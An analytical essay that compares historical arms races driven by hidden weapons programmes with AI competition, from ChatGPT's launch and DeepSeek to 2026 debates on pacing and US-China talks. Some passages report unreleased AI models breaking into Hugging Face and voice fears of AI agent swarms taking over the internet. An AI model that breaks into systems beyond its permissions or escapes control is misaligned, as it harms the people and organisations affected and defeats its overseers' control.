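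The evidence that Soviet officials thought the American renunciation was false comes mainly from people who worked on the programme. Ken Alibek, a senior official who moved to the US in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues thought the renunciation was a cover story. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Soviet biologists who said they put speed before safety partly because the US might catch up. If the biologists were describing the years after 1969, this suggests they thought the US was still competing.

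Such recollections are weak evidence of why the Soviet programme grew. People who broke a treaty have an obvious motive to say that they thought the other side was breaking it too. Even if the Soviet government had believed the renunciation, it might have expanded the programme, since a secret weapon gives a bigger advantage when nobody else has one. The programme's growth fits opportunism as well as it fits the idea that suspicion drives racing.

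### South Africa's bomb and Sputnik

South Africa began working towards a nuclear weapon in 1971, assembled its first in 1979, and had six by 1990, before dismantling them all. The US was suspicious enough to stop selling it nuclear fuel, but no neighbour started a bomb programme in response. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the programme's secrecy helped prevent a race, because rivals did not know how far behind they were.

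Secrecy may have had little to do with why South Africa's bomb did not start an arms race. The country's neighbours were mostly poor and had no realistic way to build a bomb, and the two superpowers already had thousands of nuclear weapons and no need to catch up, so an announcement might not have started a race either. The case shows that a hidden bomb does not always start a race, but it is poor evidence that an announced one would have.

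Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, is a better test because the US could respond. Each superpower knew that the other had a satellite programme, but President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. After the Soviet launch on 4 October 1957, he gave the delayed American project new priority. An American launch failed in December, and another succeeded in January. Bird and Bird also credit the Soviet missile and satellite successes with prompting new student aid and science programmes, and new or faster funding for about a dozen strategic weapons programmes.

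Sputnik, a visible success, therefore had an effect that years of partly hidden work had not had. But it also made the hidden Soviet missile programme more frightening, because it suggested that Khrushchev's boasts might be true. Without Sputnik, fewer Americans would probably have believed in the missile gap.

### When hidden capability led to racing

What a government believed about its rival predicted its response much better than what the rival really had:

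| Hidden programme | What the rival believed | What it really was | The rival's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | Possibly ahead | Early research | Crash programme |
| American atomic bomb, seen from Moscow | Possibly a trick | A huge project, well ahead | Small project until Hiroshima |
| Soviet hydrogen bomb, 1950 | Possibly ahead | About level | Decision to develop one |
| Soviet ICBMs, 1961 | 50 to 200 missiles | 4 missiles | Large build-up |
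| American biological weapons after 1969 | Probably continuing | Ended | Expansion |
| South African atomic bomb | Suspected | Six bombs by 1990 | No regional race |

A completely secret programme can't alarm rivals. Germany, for example, did not speed up its work in response to the American bomb project. Its leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, was interned in England when he heard about Hiroshima, and at first he doubted that the weapon was atomic. But Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, cautions that Germany's failure to build a bomb is not strong evidence that American secrecy worked. German officials may have received reports and ignored them, as the Soviet security chief Lavrentiy Beria nearly did.

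Rivals were most likely to race when they knew that a programme existed, thought it could be decisive, and had no good way to measure it. Worst-case planning is most tempting under these conditions. Knowing about a programme wasn't enough to make rivals take the threat seriously. Soviet leaders had detailed reports about the American bomb but didn't grasp its importance until the US used it.

These cases are also a biased sample. Historians write about famous races and seldom about the occasions when a government suspected a rival and did nothing, so the table can't show how often hidden capability leads to racing.

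Domestic politics explains much about these races that uncertainty alone does not. In the missile gap, the Air Force stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile threat and gave the highest forecast. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Officials leaked alarming estimates to politicians who wanted to discredit Eisenhower, and Fred Kaplan's chapter in Bird and Bird's collection argues that self-interest drove much of the American response. But the Army and Navy forecasts were also far too high, so uncertainty misled even people with no obvious reason to exaggerate.

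If uncertainty had been the main cause of these races, they should have slowed once it cleared. The Manhattan Project did not slow after the Strasbourg findings, and the US deployed most of its ICBMs after the September 1961 intelligence estimate. The war with Japan and the expected growth of Soviet forces partly explain this. Even so, good information seems to have had less effect in stopping these programmes than uncertainty had in starting them. By the time the information was available, the programmes had budgets, staff and new purposes.

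### How far the comparison with AI goes

The historical competitors were governments, mostly at war or preparing for one. AI companies risk bankruptcy rather than invasion, and they have to sell products. The US could not buy a Soviet missile and test it, but an AI company can buy and test most of its rivals' products every few months. This should make wild overestimates less common, at least for companies that release their models regularly. But executives and investors who want to spend more on chips have an incentive like the Air Force's, because they benefit if others believe a rival is ahead.

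AI also develops faster than missile forces did. The US took four years to settle whether there was a missile gap, and the Soviet force was still small by then. Most documented delays between an AI model's first internal use and its release last weeks or months. A mistaken fear about one model may therefore not last long, but a year-long investigation would describe models that no longer matter.

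Stealing weapons secrets saved less time than stealing an AI model could. A spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945, but the Soviets still needed four more years to find uranium, build reactors and check the design. Carnegie Quarterly cites estimates that they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without stolen information, which would mean spying saved them two or three years. Someone who stole a trained AI model could use it as soon as they had enough chips to run it.

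Nuclear tests and missile bases are also much easier to observe than AI capabilities. The US detected the first Soviet atomic test from a distance through its fallout, and Truman announced it three weeks later, before the Soviet Union had said anything. Training a powerful model produces no fallout, and although satellites can count data centres as they once counted launch sites, a data centre's purpose is less obvious because it has many possible uses.

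## Whether hidden models have driven AI competition so far

Historians can compare what governments feared with what their rivals had because many of the archives are open. AI companies' internal records are still closed, so the evidence about their motives consists of press reports, public statements and the dates of their decisions. Showing that a rival's hidden model made a company race would require evidence that the company's leaders suspected the model existed and would have acted differently had they known the truth. A company that speeds up because it is losing customers to a rival's product is also racing, but not because of secrecy.

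### A rumour before ChatGPT

The best evidence that hidden models have driven competition is OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Roose (2023) reported in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* that OpenAI had been preparing to release GPT-4 early the next year. In mid-November, its leaders told staff to release a chatbot quickly using an older model, and ChatGPT launched 13 days later. Some executives feared that rivals would upstage them by releasing their own chatbots before GPT-4 was ready. They also wanted user feedback to help improve GPT-4.

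According to *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (Hao and Warzel, 2023), rumours had spread inside OpenAI that its rival Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, was developing a chatbot.

The rumour was true, but Anthropic had decided that summer to keep testing its chatbot, Claude, rather than launch it. OpenAI seems to have been roughly right about its rival's capabilities but wrong about its plans. If OpenAI had known about the decision, it would have had less reason to hurry. It might have hurried anyway, because Anthropic could have changed its mind, and Google had been demonstrating a chatbot called LaMDA since 2021.

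Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, some of whom may be the same people, and no internal document confirms them. But they agree on the main point, and a 13-day deadline is hard to explain if OpenAI felt no pressure. Fear of an unreleased rival probably brought the launch forward, by a few months at most. That fear didn't make OpenAI's models better, because the company had finished training GPT-4 in August.

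ChatGPT's launch then set off much more racing than the rumour had. In December 2022, Google's management declared a "code red" and moved teams onto AI products, and in February it announced its own chatbot, Bard. Google was reacting to a product that millions of people were using and that threatened its search business. It had unreleased models of its own and didn't need to guess about OpenAI's.

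### DeepSeek's uncounted chips

When DeepSeek alarmed the American AI industry in January 2025, most of the important information was public. Anyone could download its R1 model and read how it worked. DeepSeek had also reported that the final training run for V3, the model underlying R1, used 2,048 Nvidia chips and cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, excluding earlier research.

DeepSeek did not say how many chips it had in total. On 23 January, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100 chips, which it couldn't discuss because American export controls banned their sale to China. Wang gave no evidence. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated a similar total, but for a mix of chips, many of which Nvidia had been allowed to sell in China.

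DeepSeek was less frightening to competitors who suspected it had a hidden stock of chips. If it had nearly matched American models with only 2,048 chips, American companies were wasting tens of billions of dollars on larger clusters. Investors took that possibility seriously, and Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value on 27 January 2025. If DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, its success was much less surprising. Amodei argued that month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that V3 was roughly what one would expect from the steady fall in AI costs. He concluded that the US should tighten its export controls on chips, which would slow China down without requiring American companies to speed up.

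President Trump called DeepSeek's release of R1 a wake-up call for American industry, and Altman promised to bring OpenAI's launches forward. Both were responding to a model that anyone could test. The largest spending plans announced that January also came too early to be a response to the alarm, because companies take months to prepare plans of that size. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, on 21 January, the day after R1 came out. Meta announced on 24 January that it would invest $60 to $65 billion that year.

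DeepSeek had released a preview of a reasoning model in November 2024 and V3 in December, so its rivals could have seen most of its progress before R1 if they had been paying attention. Secrecy might therefore explain only part of why R1 was such a shock.

### Reactions to Mythos and to unreleased theorem-provers

Claude Mythos Preview should be a good test of whether hidden capability makes rivals race. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model was a large jump in capability, but let almost nobody use it because of the danger from hackers. If hidden capability does make rivals race, some of them should have sped up between then and June, when a comparable model went on general sale.

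No rival's leaders seem to have said, in a public statement or leaked document, that Mythos made them compete harder. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month Anthropic announced Mythos, but it must have nearly finished that model before the announcement. Rivals also knew a good deal about Mythos, because Anthropic published long test results and Google was one of its partners. They knew much more about it than OpenAI had known about Claude in 2022.

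The public evidence from China is mostly about hacking, the ability that made Mythos famous. Moonshot removed some of that ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it, and officials proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software. A country rushing to show that it could match Mythos would probably have done neither. But a government that had secretly decided to build its own hacking model could have done both, since neither would stop it from using that model.

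In mathematics, companies have reacted faster to rivals' unreleased models. Twice in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of the same result within a day of each other. Each time, the second company to publish had probably already done the work and was hurrying to share the credit, so the episodes are weak evidence about whether either company sped up its development.

The people who know most about hidden models often want to slow down. Mills reports that recent breakthroughs shocked researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that some insiders think companies should stop training new models, while others believe the control problems can be fixed. Employees who knew about the unreleased models also told Mills they feared that executives would put profits before safety. That commercial motive would exist even if everyone could see what every rival had.

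### Would a rival press ahead unseen?

The debate on pacing began in earnest on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years training models there and at OpenAI. In *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, Mok (2026) quotes his accusation that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

Four days later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress and gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and unreleased OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei worried that a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Much of the evidence for both reasons came from inside AI companies, so in this case hidden capability led a chief executive to argue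 for restraint.

Amodei proposed that AI companies host outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic immediately committed only to hosting evaluators, and the other two steps depend on rivals.

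The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX soon expressed support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Fudenberg and Koh explain that pacing is difficult partly because each firm may believe that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

A company that believes its rival won't slow down may expect the rival to refuse openly. Better information about the rival's models would then be little help. Or the company may expect its rival to promise to slow down and then cheat in secret. In that case, secrecy is one of the causes of the race, and inspections could solve the problem.

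Amodei seems to fear hidden AI development, but that may not be his only reason to compete. In November, he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). In December, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), he said he would support a verifiable global pause that included China. His demand for verification is evidence of this fear. But he also wants the US to keep its lead and to deny China advanced chips, and he could want both even if he knew exactly what models every Chinese laboratory had.

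Trump's public statements fit the open form better. Rendall and colleagues quote him proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the US is ahead of China and everyone else, so fear of a hidden Chinese lead is not his stated reason for racing. He may be more worried in private, since presidents have reasons to sound confident.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, how long the lead would last, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter.

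These questions are a good objection to the fear that China is hiding a lead of a few months. Most of the gaps that outsiders have measured between internal and public models are about that size. The objection is weaker if AI is speeding up AI research, because a small lead could then grow quickly. Rendall and colleagues are less worried about China's intentions than Trump or Amodei are. They conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the US should avoid provoking it.

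Chinese critics objected mainly to things they could see. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay further proof that the US wanted "technological hegemony". The policy observer Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to restrict its chips and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Disclosing every American internal model would not answer Xiang's or Xiao's complaint, and might make Xiang's more bitter if the American lead turned out to be larger than it looked.

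### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to share

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and China set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, but they have not publicly agreed to tell each other about unreleased models. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

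According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models "before their release". This is as close as the talks have come to the subject of hidden capability. But a government could explain how to test unreleased models without revealing that it has one or how well that model performed. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) also points out that the exchange includes no commitment to slow down.

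The incident channel might occasionally reveal a hidden model. An unreleased model caused the break-in at Hugging Face, and a similar accident affecting the other country could lead to a warning. In September, it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

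Each side would learn little about the other's progress even from a channel that worked well. Suppose the US thinks there is a 30% chance that China has a strong secret model. Suppose also that such a model would have a 20% chance of causing a serious incident in a year, and that China would report half of those incidents. A year without an alert should then lower the US estimate only to about 28%. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding after an accident, which is why the two governments created it.

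*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In September, Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Nothing made public since suggests that the joint guardrails would cover unreleased models.

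### Secret moves in a role-playing game

The people running role-playing games can watch players keep and discover secrets, though the games can't show what AI companies have done. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* covers 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. In the original version, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and decides which AI research to pursue, without knowing what the others are choosing. If a team keeps either decision secret, the facilitator works out the result in private.

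Players used this secrecy often. Most teams deceived others in private while condemning unethical behaviour in public. For example, a team might sign a treaty not to advance AI until the safety research was complete, then secretly break it. Theft of models or research methods was among the most common events in the games, and it often surprised its victims near the end of a game.

Agreements to slow down were rare in the games, and at least one party usually broke them, which fits the fear that a rival would press ahead unseen. In some games, the facilitator privately asked each party whether it would comply, and made cheating easier or harder depending on how much work had gone into verification. The best outcomes tended to follow years of trust-building and treaties with strong verification.

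However, technology companies in the games almost always raced, even when all the research was public. Runners-up also sometimes attacked the leader because they had learned, through published research or spying, that it was close to very advanced AI. Secrecy may still have added to instability. Building up cyber power seemed more destabilising than building up military forces, and the facilitators thought this might be because cyber capabilities, unlike armies, can grow in secret.

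This is weak evidence about causes. No one ran matching games with and without the option of secrecy, so the effect of secrecy can't be separated from the effects of other factors. The findings are the recollections of three facilitators who helped design the game, ruled on the players' moves and then wrote the paper. They filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules also set conditions for victory, which encourages racing. Many players worked on AI or were training to do so, so they may have been acting out what they already believed about AI companies.

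### Revenue, investors and visible releases

Commercial competition is a simpler explanation for most of the racing. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of companies competing for market share and investors' money. By September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had recorded two profitable quarters in a row. A company in that position has reason to develop quickly whether or not it suspects a rival of hiding anything. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote in September that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom" and in November that being ahead accelerates the field.

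If commercial pressure is the main cause, companies should react most strongly to rivals' successful products. They should also keep racing when they believe they are ahead. If hidden capability is the main cause, they should react to rumours and unexplained results, and relax when they learn that a rival has less than they feared. The cases fit the commercial explanation better:

| Case | What was hidden | What was public | Most likely reason for the response |
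|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launches ChatGPT, 2022 | Anthropic's chatbot, and its decision to keep testing | Google's demonstrations of LaMDA | Fear of an unreleased rival |
| Google's "code red", 2022 | GPT-4 | ChatGPT's popularity | A successful product |
| American reaction to DeepSeek, 2025 | The total number of chips | R1's weights and methods | A cheap, open model |
| OpenAI's "code red", 2025 | Google's next models | Gemini 3 and its excellent reviews | A successful product |
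| Reaction to Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | The model, for almost everyone | Detailed test results | No documented speeding up |
| Refusal to pause without China, 2026 | Rivals' internal progress | Export controls, and the stated aim of staying ahead | Fear of secret cheating, and a wish to lead |

Only the first row is a fairly clear case of a company hurrying because of something it couldn't see, and the evidence is two press reports. The last row supports both explanations. Companies that already want to win may start racing without secrecy, but secrecy gives each of them a reason not to stop first.

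The table probably undercounts the effect of hidden models. A company that doubled its research budget after hearing about a rival's internal model would have no reason to reveal why, and would more likely tell investors that demand was growing. Outsiders would then count the increase as commercial racing. Governments are even less likely to explain their decisions, and revenue is a poor explanation for military programmes.

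The two causes can also work together. Investors, like rivals, can't test an unreleased model, but they may pay for what they think it will become. When OpenAI or Anthropic publishes a famous proof by an unreleased model, a competitor may have to spend more on research to convince its own investors that it isn't falling behind. The competitor would be racing for money, but a hidden model would have increased how much it had to spend to keep competing.
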